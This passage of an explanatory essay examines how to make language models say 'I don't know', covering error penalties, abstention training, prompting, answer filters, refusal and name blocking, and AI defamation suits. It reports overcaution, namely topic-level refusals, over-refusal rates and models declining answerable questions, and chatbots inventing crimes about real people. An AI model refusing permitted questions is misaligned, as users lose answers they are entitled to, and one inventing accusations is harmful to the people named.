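The first column is ordinary accuracy, where the safeguard lowers every model's score. Under a closed rubric, the penalty doesn't change the answers, so the difference between the first two columns is the error rate. The safeguard cut Gemini's errors from 28% to 9% of questions, GPT-5's from 44% to 14%, Grok's from 47% to 15% and Claude's from 30% to 20%. With even a 1-point penalty, a developer who went by the score would adopt the safeguard for all four models.

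With an open rubric, the safeguard helped every model at every penalty, including zero. But Kalai and colleagues changed the safeguard for the zero-penalty case, which makes that result less impressive. The instructions there told the models never to abstain, so the second step chose the better of the two answers instead of withholding both.

At the higher penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though each question included the scoring rule. A program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher than all four.

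The closed-rubric figures help explain this. Gemini got about 72% of the questions it answered right, and the other three models got between 51% and 55%. All four shares exceed the 50% threshold for a 1-point penalty, three of them barely, but fall short of the 75% threshold for a 3-point penalty. The safeguard raises the shares to about 87% for Gemini, 75% for GPT-5, 71% for Grok and 63% for Claude. These are still below the 90% threshold for a 9-point penalty, so under a closed rubric with that penalty, all four models would score higher by never answering, even with the safeguard.

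SimpleQA's questions cover obscure matters, such as the years Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. The same models would presumably be right far more often on everyday questions and score well above zero, but a question about a small-town school treasurer is more like one from SimpleQA.

The models did respond to the stated penalty. Without the safeguard, stating a 1-point penalty raised Grok's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. With one exception, the models also abstained more each time the threshold rose, but still not enough. Claude also withheld some correct answers. Without instructions, it left about a third of the questions unanswered, and telling it to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%.

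Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylized. They used default settings and did not try to make the comparison between models fair, so the table is not a ranking. The table also shows only that an error penalty would favor this safeguard, not that a company would pay for it. The safeguard requires two answers and a comparison for every question, which at least doubles the computing.

### Training with a penalty

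A developer can also apply the penalty during training, so that the model learns to abstain without instructions about points. Mohamadi and colleagues used this approach on logic puzzles and mathematics problems, and call their version Reinforced Hesitation.

On the mathematics problems, a penalty of 1 led the model to avoid about five errors in every hundred problems while losing only one correct answer. Raising the penalty to 10 prevented another three or four errors but eliminated about 25 correct answers. The moderate penalty was worthwhile here, but the severe one would be worthwhile only if errors really are as harmful as it implies.

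On the logic puzzles, each copy of the model did best under penalties close to the one it had trained with. The copy trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points when errors carried no penalty, but −2.36 when rescored with a 20-point penalty. The copy trained with a 10-point penalty averaged 0.56 under that 20-point penalty.

The copy trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle and so scored zero. This was not the best response to the penalty, because another copy of the same model could earn 0.56 points per puzzle by answering selectively. A 20-point penalty makes answering worthwhile only when the model is at least about 95% likely to be right. The model could reach that level of reliability on many of the easier puzzles, but training did not lead it to answer them.

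The copy trained with a penalty of 10 nearly had the same outcome. After about 80 training steps, it was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it abstained on only 10% of them, while still abstaining on more than 95% of the hard ones.

A likely reason why a model gets stuck always saying "I don't know" is that this kind of training works by comparison. The model produces several responses to the same question, and training favors those that earn more than the others. A penalty can therefore teach a model when to abstain only while the model is still trying both answering and abstaining. If every response is "I don't know", they all earn 0, and the model has no reason to start answering again. Terven and colleagues describe the opposite problem, where every response is an answer. Changing the penalty then has no effect on which response earns the most, so the model gets no push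 towards abstaining.

Ideally, a single model would also guess freely at trivia but make accusations cautiously. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by varying the penalty for errors during training and stating it in each prompt. The model abstained only slightly more as the stated penalty rose, and it did worse than separate models each trained with one fixed penalty.

Another approach, which Damani and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), rewards accurate confidence instead of abstention. It is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model states a confidence, q, along with its answer. A correct answer earns 1 point as usual, but every answer then loses the square of the gap between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, while one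 stated with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

A model does best under this rule by reporting its true confidence. Its average reward is then p², which is never below zero, so RLCR alone gives the model no reason to abstain. A model that knows nothing about Okafor's birthday should still name a date and add that it is 0.3% confident. The company can compare that confidence with any threshold before showing the answer to a user, and it can change the threshold later without retraining the model.

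Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation with an RLCR-type model on the mathematics problems. The two did equally well when errors had no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher whenever there was one, particularly a large one. This is some evidence that training directly for the decision one cares about works better. But Mohamadi and colleagues invented Reinforced Hesitation, so I would want to see someone else repeat the comparison.

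### Announcing the penalty in a prompt

Many businesses build products on a model they can't retrain. They can only give it instructions, and the evidence is mixed on whether that is enough.

Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models almost never abstained, despite warnings about the penalty for errors. Their error rates hardly changed as the stated penalty rose from 1 point to 100, which raises the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 99%. Models trained to reason at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the rest, and some of them became less accurate under the higher penalties.

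In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with fuller instructions. They asked the model to state its confidence and told it the payoffs. In their main test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4, so the threshold for answering was 70% confidence. They also gave the model five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

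They also used a good method to check whether a model abstains on the right questions. Whenever a model abstained, they asked it again and required a best guess. If the guess was wrong, the abstention had prevented an error, and if it was right, the abstention had withheld a correct answer. The table shows their results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set that emphasizes little-known facts. Coverage is the share of questions the model answered.

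| Instructions to GPT-5 mini | Coverage | Wrong, among answers given | Errors that abstention prevented | Correct answers that the model still gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

Permission alone to say "I don't know" produced the lowest error rate, but it made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, answered only 0.2% of the questions. Without a stated payoff, the model has no indication of how uncertain it should be before abstaining, so its threshold may fall almost anywhere.

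I-CALM avoided that extreme, though more than a third of GPT-5 mini's answers were still wrong. For this model, it was slightly less effective than simply keeping the same number of answers, chosen by highest stated confidence. Averaged over three models, I-CALM separated good answers from bad ones 29% better than the best alternative with the same coverage. In tests of its separate components, the announced payoff for abstaining had the most influence, and asking the model to state its confidence helped prevent blanket abstention.

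The two studies differ in their questions, models and prompts, so it is hard to say why one found an effect and the other found hardly any. Mohamadi and colleagues offered no points for abstaining, and most of their questions call for reasoning instead of recall. A model may be better at detecting that a person is unfamiliar than at detecting a mistake in its own calculation. If so, prompts might work comparatively well for questions about private individuals. But Terven and colleagues also tested recall, and the threshold in the prompt had little effect on their model. When told to answer only if its confidence exceeded 65% or 85%, it answered 79% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong.

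### Filtering answers instead of retraining the model

Terven and colleagues have made the most direct comparison so far of two approaches: training a model to abstain, and leaving it unchanged while a separate mechanism decides which answers to show. They tested Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized, openly available model, on 2,000 test questions from TriviaQA. They scored each method at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which correspond to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7 points for a wrong answer, on a scale where always abstaining earns zero.

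For the first approach, they trained the model by reinforcement learning with a reward that penalized errors, in four variants with three runs each. For the second, the unchanged model proposed an answer, and a separate component, the selector, estimated the probability that the answer was right. The user saw the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. The selector was a second copy of the model with a small set of added parameters, trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers, each marked right or wrong.

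The paper also included a simpler alternative to the selector. This method asked the original model whether its own answer was true, then used 500 further questions to convert the model's score for "true" into a realistic probability that the answer was correct.

| Method (TriviaQA) | Coverage | Wrong, among answers given | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
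| Reinforcement learning, best variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Cheap filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Always abstain | 0% | none | 0 |

The selector answered more questions than the simple filter and made fewer errors, and this held in all three of its training runs. Much of the gain came at the 85% threshold, where the simple filter released only two answers out of 2,000, both correct. At that threshold, the selector answered about 21% of the questions, with an error rate of 11%.

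The reinforcement learning results varied so much between runs that none of the planned comparisons between the variants was conclusive. Three of the four variants scored slightly below what a model would score by always abstaining. This isn't strong evidence against training models to abstain, because each run used only 504 questions, and in an earlier round of experiments the same model scored 0.17 points higher after training with error penalties than after training with right-or-wrong rewards. But in that earlier round, Terven and colleagues could not show that penalty training beat the simple filter, which needs no retraining.

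The selector did much worse on another set of questions, NQ-Open, without being adjusted for it. It still beat the low-compute filter on average, but 43% of the answers it released were wrong and its score was slightly negative, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. A company that tuned a selector on trivia could not assume that it would work for questions about criminal records.

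Part of the problem is that the automatic grader accepted only answers that matched a list of wordings. A reviewer, with suggestions from ChatGPT, checked 150 responses and found that 40 the grader had marked as errors were right in substance. Correcting them left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged, and its estimated score on NQ-Open stayed just below zero. But a model that trains with such a grader loses points for some true answers, and a higher penalty increases that loss.

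### Public tests that deduct points

Tests that penalize errors have existed for some time, but few developers treat the scores as headline results. In a preprint, Kalai and colleagues quote a statement in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community." They propose adding stated penalties for errors to the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench for software repair.

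Two evaluations that penalize errors are AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Both add one point for a correct answer, deduct one for a wrong answer and give nothing for an abstention. Kalai and colleagues consider the resulting 50% confidence threshold for answering unsuitable for some questions, but arguably better than the threshold of zero under accuracy scoring.

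GPT-5.5's results on AA-Omniscience show how mild a 1-point penalty for wrong answers is. According to the website Live in the Future, the model answered 57% of the questions correctly when OpenAI released it in April 2026, a record for the test at the time. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining. It therefore got about 38% of all questions wrong and scored roughly 0.19 points per question. With a 3-point penalty, the same answers would score about −0.57 points per question.

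If a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and deducts 1 for an error, a model that is right more than half the time can guess at almost everything and still do well. It would score higher by withholding its weakest guesses, so the penalty does reward abstention. But a 1-point penalty gives a false accusation only as much weight as a correct answer. A model that was 55% confident that Okafor had been convicted of embezzlement would therefore score better, on average, by saying so than by abstaining.

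## Abstention, refusal and name blocking compared

A company that worries about false accusations can raise the penalty for errors until its model abstains more often. It can also reduce false accusations without considering the model's confidence, by forbidding the subject, filtering out certain names or printing a warning under every reply.

### What each response depends on

Abstention depends on the model's confidence in a particular claim. A model might therefore state Okafor's job, which appears on the school's website, but abstain on whether she has a conviction. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "knowledge refusal" when a model declines because it lacks information rather than for safety reasons.

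Topic-level refusal depends on the subject of the question. A developer can train a model to refuse a subject, or forbid it in the system prompt, a standing instruction that the company adds to every conversation. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, consider system prompts that tell a model to say nothing about people, or nothing that might be defamatory. They expect both to be fallible and to make the model worse at answering legitimate questions about people. To follow the second instruction exactly, a model would also have to distinguish true accusations from false ones, because only false statements are defamatory.

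The simplest name block searches for an exact match with a person's full name. Binns and Edwards warn that such filters block both too little and too much. A filter for "Dana Okafor" would miss "Ms. Okafor" and "the treasurer of the school on Mill Street", either of which could identify her to her neighbors. It would also block replies about her prize-winning roses or about another Dana Okafor. OpenAI has blocked the names of several people who complained, apparently including Alexander Hanff, whom ChatGPT had declared dead.

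The same general disclaimer that the chatbot can make mistakes appears whether the chatbot reports a real conviction or an invented one, so it doesn't help the user tell them apart.

### Four questions, four policies

The table shows what a chatbot would do under each policy if the abstaining model is well calibrated, the topic-level refusal covers accusations against named people, and the name block covers only Okafor.

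| Question | Abstention | Topic-level refusal | Name block | General disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a former governor have a fraud conviction? (He does, and every newspaper covered it.) | Correct answer | Refusal | Correct answer | Correct answer and a warning |
| When is a private person's birthday? | "I don't know" | A guess | A guess | A guess and a warning |
| Does Dana Okafor have a conviction for embezzlement? (She doesn't.) | "I don't know" | Refusal | No reply | Possibly an invented conviction and a warning |
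| Does a certain dentist have a conviction for smuggling? (He doesn't, but a famous smuggler has the same name.) | "I don't know", if the model keeps the two men apart | Refusal | Possibly a false accusation | Possibly a false accusation and a warning |

Every policy except the disclaimer protects Okafor, but only abstention also gives the right response to the other three questions. The topic-level refusal withholds the governor's conviction, which is public knowledge, but doesn't prevent invented birthdays because a birthday isn't an accusation. The name block leaves the dentist unprotected until he complains. If the company then blocks his name too, the chatbot can no longer discuss the smuggler.

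The dentist is also the hardest case for abstention. The model may assign 99% probability to the true claim that a man with that name went to prison for smuggling, even though the user asked about the dentist. Abstention should depend on the model's confidence in the claim about the dentist, so the model has to detect that two people share the name. According to Binns and Edwards, an aerospace expert sued after a chatbot attributed to him the acts of a convicted terrorist with the same name.

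A larger example, with invented figures, shows the trade-off more clearly. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions for which the model's most probable answer is that a named person committed a crime. The model is 95% confident in 600 of these answers and 40% confident in the other 400. It is perfectly calibrated, so 730 of the accusations are true and 270 are false. The abstaining model declines to answer when its confidence is below 75%. The name block covers ten of the people the model would falsely accuse, each the subject of one question.

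| Policy | True accusations given | False accusations given | Coverage | Accuracy among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | 730 | 270 | 100% | 73% |
| Name block | 730 | 260 | 99% | 74% |
| Abstention | 570 | 30 | 60% | 95% |
| Topic-level refusal | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

Topic-level refusal eliminates false accusations, which abstention can't do unless the model is certain of everything it says. A company that cares only about avoiding false accusations should refuse the whole topic. The name block keeps every true accusation, but only because it changes so few answers. Abstention removes about nine-tenths of the false accusations and keeps nearly four-fifths of the true ones.

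Abstention still withholds 160 true accusations, because the model assigns them the same 40% confidence as the 240 false accusations it withholds. To recover the true ones, the model would need more information about the people concerned, perhaps from a search of court records. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the model is already perfectly calibrated.

### Telling the policies apart from outside

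Careful abstention and crude refusal both reduce coverage, the share of questions a model answers, so a drop in coverage doesn't show which one occurred. Accuracy on the questions the model answers is more informative, because it should rise when the model withholds doubtful answers and stay about the same when it refuses at random. But a model can have perfect accuracy if it answers two easy questions and refuses the rest.

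The comparison should also measure over-refusal, which means declining a question the model could have answered correctly and harmlessly. In the example above, the over-refusal rate is 22% for abstention and 100% for topic-level refusal. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, a safety report from April 2025, includes a test of over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as translating the question "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. On this test, o3 scored 0.84 and o4-mini 0.81, where 1 would mean the model never refused such a request. The test concerns safety rules, so it is weak evidence of how often the models over-refuse questions about people's criminal records.

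Zong and colleagues, who made models guess after each abstention, combine the two kinds of mistake in one score, the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. The abstaining model in the example scores 0.89 − 0.22 = 0.67. Topic-level refusal scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as refusing at random. On little-known facts, GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 with no special instructions, 0.35 with permission to say "I don't know" and 0.44 with the paper's full prompt.

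An auditor who can't extract a guess from the chatbot could instead change one part of the question at a time. If the chatbot declines to discuss Okafor's record but confirms the governor's conviction, it isn't refusing the whole topic. If it won't mention Okafor's roses either, but will discuss "the treasurer of the school on Mill Street", it probably has a filter on her name.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. DeepSeek and Qwen, both from Chinese companies, refused more often when the person was Chinese. Two Russian models refused most often about people born in Russia. Low confidence is unlikely to explain these refusals, because a Russian company's model presumably has more information about Russian politicians than about most others.

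The form of a refusal is also evidence of its cause. Noels and colleagues attribute error messages and identical stock replies to separate filters, and more varied refusals to the model's training. But automatic graders can misclassify replies. The grader recorded a refusal when Gemini responded to a question about Michael Collins by explaining that the name belonged to both an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, which is close to an ideal reply for an ambiguous name.

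Even a plain "I don't know" is weak evidence of low confidence. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes an experiment that gave models logic problems and replaced the answer option "Unknown" with random words, such as "Triangular". Models chose "Triangular" on more than 30% of the problems in one set and 14–21% in another, almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". They seem to have chosen the extra option whatever it meant. This may matter less for open questions, which have no list of options.

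An abstention can also contain a falsehood. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist and examined 64 replies in which they abstained. About 36% also made specific claims about related things, and 17% included something false or invented. A chatbot might tell a parent that it has no information about Okafor, then invent a conviction for her predecessor.

### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

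The tables assume that a model decides whether to abstain based on its confidence in the claim. Research on the internal workings of models suggests that abstention often depends, more crudely, on whether the model recognizes the person.

Ferrando and colleagues examined Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many distinct patterns called features. When they asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, some features were active almost only for names the model had facts about, and others almost only for names it didn't. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity feature, while the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity feature.

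To test whether these features affect abstention, the researchers changed the features' strength while the model was answering. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma model made it decline nearly all of 100 test questions, and could even make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, after the model had correctly declined the same question without the change. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

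Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism. According to the summary in *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model declines to answer by default, and known-entity features suppress that default. When a name is unfamiliar, nothing suppresses the default, and the model outputs an apology that it can't answer.

This works well when the model can answer questions about the names it recognizes, but it can recognize a name and still lack the answer. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Features for known names were weakly active, and when researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked the same question about a less famous researcher. The model apparently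 recognized Karpathy well enough to switch off its "I can't answer" response, but not well enough to name one of his papers. The experiments needed unusually strong interventions, so these features are probably only part of the explanation.

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured the gap between recognition and knowledge in four Polish models of different sizes. He gave them the names of 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 he had invented, along with similar sets of writers, musicians and cities. A simple measure of a model's internal activity, taken before it began to answer, distinguished famous names from invented ones at least 95% of the time, even in the smallest model.

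Getting facts about the athletes right was much harder. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete, and a model passed only if a strict grader judged all five correct. The smallest model passed for none of the 42 athletes and the largest for 19. The models often identified the person correctly but added a false achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The strict grader also failed some answers only because they had been cut short. With a more lenient grader, the models passed for between 6 and 33 athletes.

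The measure that recognized names well was poor at telling correct answers about famous athletes from false ones. Comparing the meanings of the five sampled answers worked better, succeeding on up to 87% of pairs of one correct and one false answer. This supports the two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, because two answers about the same person can disagree even when the name is familiar.

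Detecting that a name is unfamiliar doesn't always lead a model to abstain, either. Two-thirds of the 2,520 answers about athletes concerned obscure or invented people, yet the Polish models declined only twice. They contained information that a name was unfamiliar, but it almost never affected their replies. Developers therefore seem to need post-training to make models use this information to abstain, as Google did for Gemma by including examples of refusals.

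Asking a model whether it knows someone may not solve the problem. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports that models' answers to such questions reflect how well known the person is likely to be rather than what the model can recall.

A model that abstains when it doesn't recognize a name would probably decline, correctly, to discuss Okafor's record, but only because her name is unfamiliar. If she won a national teaching award and appeared in a hundred newspapers, the model might recognize her name and stop abstaining, even though it would still have no information about any conviction. The people at greatest risk may be moderately well-known people, such as local politicians and professors, whose names a model recognizes but about whom it has few facts.

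A model may also make the opposite mistake and decline a question about an obscure person even when it has good evidence for the answer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that abstention based on familiarity gives fewer answers to users who ask about little-known people and things. A company worried about defamation might accept that, since private individuals need to prove less in court than public figures do.

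Models may also contain signals closer to confidence in a claim. Ferrando and colleagues found separate features that seemed to represent uncertainty and helped predict wrong answers. A developer who wanted a model to abstain based on the claim could try using those features, but would have to test them on familiar names, where name recognition does not signal a possible error.

### How often chatbots decline questions about people

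OpenAI's PersonQA tests models on publicly available facts about people. The April 2025 system card gives these results for three models that OpenAI has since retired.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Correct minus hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | −12 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two, assuming that both percentages are shares of all the questions. OpenAI describes the test as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but if both percentages were shares of attempted answers, correct and hallucinated answers should add up to about 100%. For o1, they add up to only 63%.

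On this reading, o1 gave no answer to more than a third of the questions and was right about 75% of the time when it did answer. The newer o3 answered nearly everything and was right about 64% of the time. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false. o3 scores 12 points higher on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, but o1 scores higher if each error loses a point. PersonQA is an internal test, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, could find no further details about it, so it is unclear how many of its questions concern private people or whether any concern crimes.

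In newer tests, some models decline far more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which covers people and many other kinds of subject, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave acceptable descriptions 38.8% of the time. But Llama declined about 31% of the questions and hallucinated on 30%, whereas Gemma declined fewer than 3% and hallucinated on 59%. Llama's extra abstentions apparently replaced hallucinations rather than acceptable descriptions, though the two models may have known different things.

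Li and Shi tested 36 models on 4,685 people, companies, tools and other named things. The prompt gave each person's role and told the model to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognize them. A model earned credit only for a specific, correct fact that it couldn't have guessed from the prompt. On average, 40% of models recognized a working researcher, but only 12% recognized a gold medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. For invented people, the figure was at most 2%. Differences between the people and things explained 56% of the variation in recognition, while differences between models explained only 9%, so switching to another leading chatbot won't usually help users asking about an obscure person. The recognition score counts both "unknown" and an invented biography as failures, so it can't be used as a refusal rate.

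Noels and colleagues collected 156,486 replies about politicians, of which 3.3% were refusals and 8.8% were hallucinations. Every politician had a Wikipedia article in all six languages, so both rates would probably be higher for someone less widely documented, such as a school treasurer. The hallucination rate is also conservative, because it counts only replies that described a clearly different person. For example, when asked about a political figure called Dmitry Pavlov, one model described a boxer born in 1992. The rate would not include a reply that identified the right politician but invented a bribery conviction.

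Gemini with Google's default safety filters refused more often than any other Western model, especially about people from the United States and other developed countries. Noels and colleagues attribute this to the filters, but they list different versions of Gemini for the tests with and without them, so the filters may not be the only cause. All of the models date from 2024.

"Tell me about this person" is also a much milder request than "Has this person committed a crime?", and a model can answer it without mentioning accusations. Noels and colleagues looked for such omissions. They identified 310 politicians from developed countries outside the United States whom at least 80% of the models linked to an internationally recognized crime, such as a war crime. For 9% of them, GPT-4o left out a crime that most other models mentioned. Claude omitted more than most models, but it also gave shorter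 answers, which may explain why. A count of refusals would not include these omissions, and the user has no sign that anything is missing.

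## Which false statements the law makes costly

A chatbot that leaves out a politician's war crime may mislead its user, but the politician has no reason to sue. Most other errors carry about as little legal risk for the AI company. To cost the company money in a defamation case, a false statement must concern an identifiable person or business, harm their reputation and reach someone else. The victim must also discover it, sue and, in the United States, show that the AI company was at fault. Each requirement excludes some errors, regardless of how confident the model was in them.

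### From a false sentence to a lawsuit

Most hallucinations aren't about anyone who could sue for defamation. Defamation law doesn't cover a wrong date for Santa Anna's vice presidency, an invented drug dose or a miscount of the letter D, even if the error hurts the user badly. In early November 2026, as the Greek newspaper Proto Thema reported in *ChatGPT*, a Danish man called Klaus Elmfelt sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He claims that ChatGPT assured him that Danish law allowed him to stop paying rent without any risk of eviction, and that he withheld three months' rent, lost his home in June and ended up sleeping outdoors. Even if all these allegations are true, defamation law would not help him, because the false statement was about Danish law and not about a person.

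Cases of mistaken identity do pass this first step. One is *Battle v. Microsoft*, brought by the aerospace expert whom a chatbot confused with a terrorist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, says the error came from merging two unrelated documents about people with similar names. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* explains how this happens when a model uses search. The system retrieves pages that match a name and a few other details, such as a profession or a city, and writes a single account from them. As with the dentist and the smuggler, the model may be highly confident in each fact, so it might still make the error even if it abstains when unsure.

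The false statement must also harm someone's reputation, which excludes wrong birthdays, flattering inventions and a false "no" about a real conviction. Accusations that are true in substance are excluded too. James Keene, an author and former FBI informant, sued Google over four AI Overviews, the summaries that Google writes for its search results. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), three of them said that he was serving a life sentence, and one of those added that it was for murdering three women. The fourth said that he "was convicted of drug trafficking". In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let Keene's case continue over the life sentence but not over the drug trafficking. The judge probably rejected the drug trafficking claim because Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, though that conviction no longer stands.

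Most of these overviews appeared when someone searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth". Topic-level refusal might not have helped Keene, because a system that declines questions about crimes would still answer one about money.

Exaggerations are harder to classify than inventions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud in selling crypto tokens. A court found that he had sold them without the required registration but did not find fraud, and he settled without admitting any. He has now sued Google and X, alleging that their AI systems told users a federal court had found him responsible for fraud or deception. The Volokh Conspiracy's post notes that newspapers often face claims of this sort. One reply from X's chatbot, Grok, attributed the accusation both to the SEC, which seems correct, and to a court ruling, which does not. To avoid that error, a model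 would have to assess each attribution separately.

A false accusation must also reach someone other than its subject. If Okafor asks a chatbot about herself and nobody else does, she has no claim. If other people have asked, she may struggle to prove it, since replies vary between users and the company holds the records. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who is suing Google in Delaware, relied partly on the chatbot to show that others had received its false statements about him. It allegedly told him that it had given them to 2,843,917 users, a figure that could easily be another hallucination. The judge, Adams (2026), accepted the figure as possible in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, her opinion on whether the case could continue. She also accepted Starbuck's account of two people who had approached him about Google's claims, but warned that he might find it hard to prove who had read what.

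English law is stricter on this point because a claimant must show serious harm to reputation. According to Inforrm, a media law blog, this will probably be difficult when only one user sees a statement and doesn't believe it.

Few victims will hear of a false statement in a private chat, but a search summary can appear to everyone who looks up the same name. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026) quotes the complaint of a Utah man named Murray, who says that Google's AI Overviews invented sex crime allegations against him. According to the complaint, strangers questioned him in stores and gas stations, clients canceled contracts, and his house cleaners stopped coming. Someone treated this way would almost certainly notice, which may be why so many of the known lawsuits concern Google's search summaries, though Google's enormous number of users could also explain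 this.

Few people have sued over false AI statements. In June 2026, the Volokh Conspiracy counted Grybniak's two suits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts. Starbuck also sued Meta over a false claim that he took part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, but Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he later dropped that case.

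Section 230, a federal law that might have ended such suits early, probably doesn't apply. It protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that it doesn't protect a company whose own program composes an accusation that no source contained. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case. It also assumed, for that motion only, that an AI system's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide whether it can.

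### Why Mark Walters lost

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the American case that has progressed furthest. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several unsuccessful attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl realized the summary was false and never published it.

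Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. The Georgia trial judge let the case continue without giving reasons (Cason, 2024, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*). After both sides gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. She gave three grounds, and Inforrm points out that each alone was enough to defeat the claim.

Her first ground was that the statement had no defamatory meaning in context. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) quotes the order as finding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have concluded that the output "communicated 'actual facts'". Riehl had seen several warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had received fictional replies from it before. During this conversation, it had told him that it couldn't provide what he wanted.

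Cason also found no fault. Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice, but she held that he had not shown even negligence. According to Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a law firm's review of the early cases, an expert for OpenAI testified that the company was ahead of its competitors in trying to prevent such errors. Walters offered no rebuttal. Gibson Dunn, the firm that defended OpenAI, adds that the company's efforts to warn users were part of its answer to the negligence claim. Those warnings also helped OpenAI on the question of what the words meant.

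The third ground was damages. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that Walters admitted under questioning that the statement had not harmed him. Courts often presume harm when someone falsely accuses a person of a crime, but his admission rebutted the presumption. He also could not claim punitive damages, because Georgia law required him to ask for a correction first and he hadn't.

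The result is hard to object to, because the only reader didn't believe the accusation and its subject suffered no harm. Its effect on incentives is more debatable. An article from the think tank AEI argues that the decision encourages companies both to warn users repeatedly and to work harder at reducing errors. It clearly encourages warnings, but it gives companies less reason to reduce errors, because a company that wins on its warnings doesn't have to prove that it tried to reduce them. If a company does have to prove this, it may only need to show that it compares well with the rest of the industry, which it could do even if every model, including its own, guesses too much. OpenAI did not have to show that ChatGPT abstains when its confidence is low.

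### What a complaint changes

Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this reply would probably be false. People who complain before they sue may be in a better position. Starbuck says he first alerted Google in December 2023, in a public post addressed to the company and its chief executive. An employee corresponded with him, but wrote the following February that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 statements in his lawsuit came later, between August 14 and October 17. They include accusations of rape, a criminal conviction, and abuse of an ex-wife who doesn't exist.

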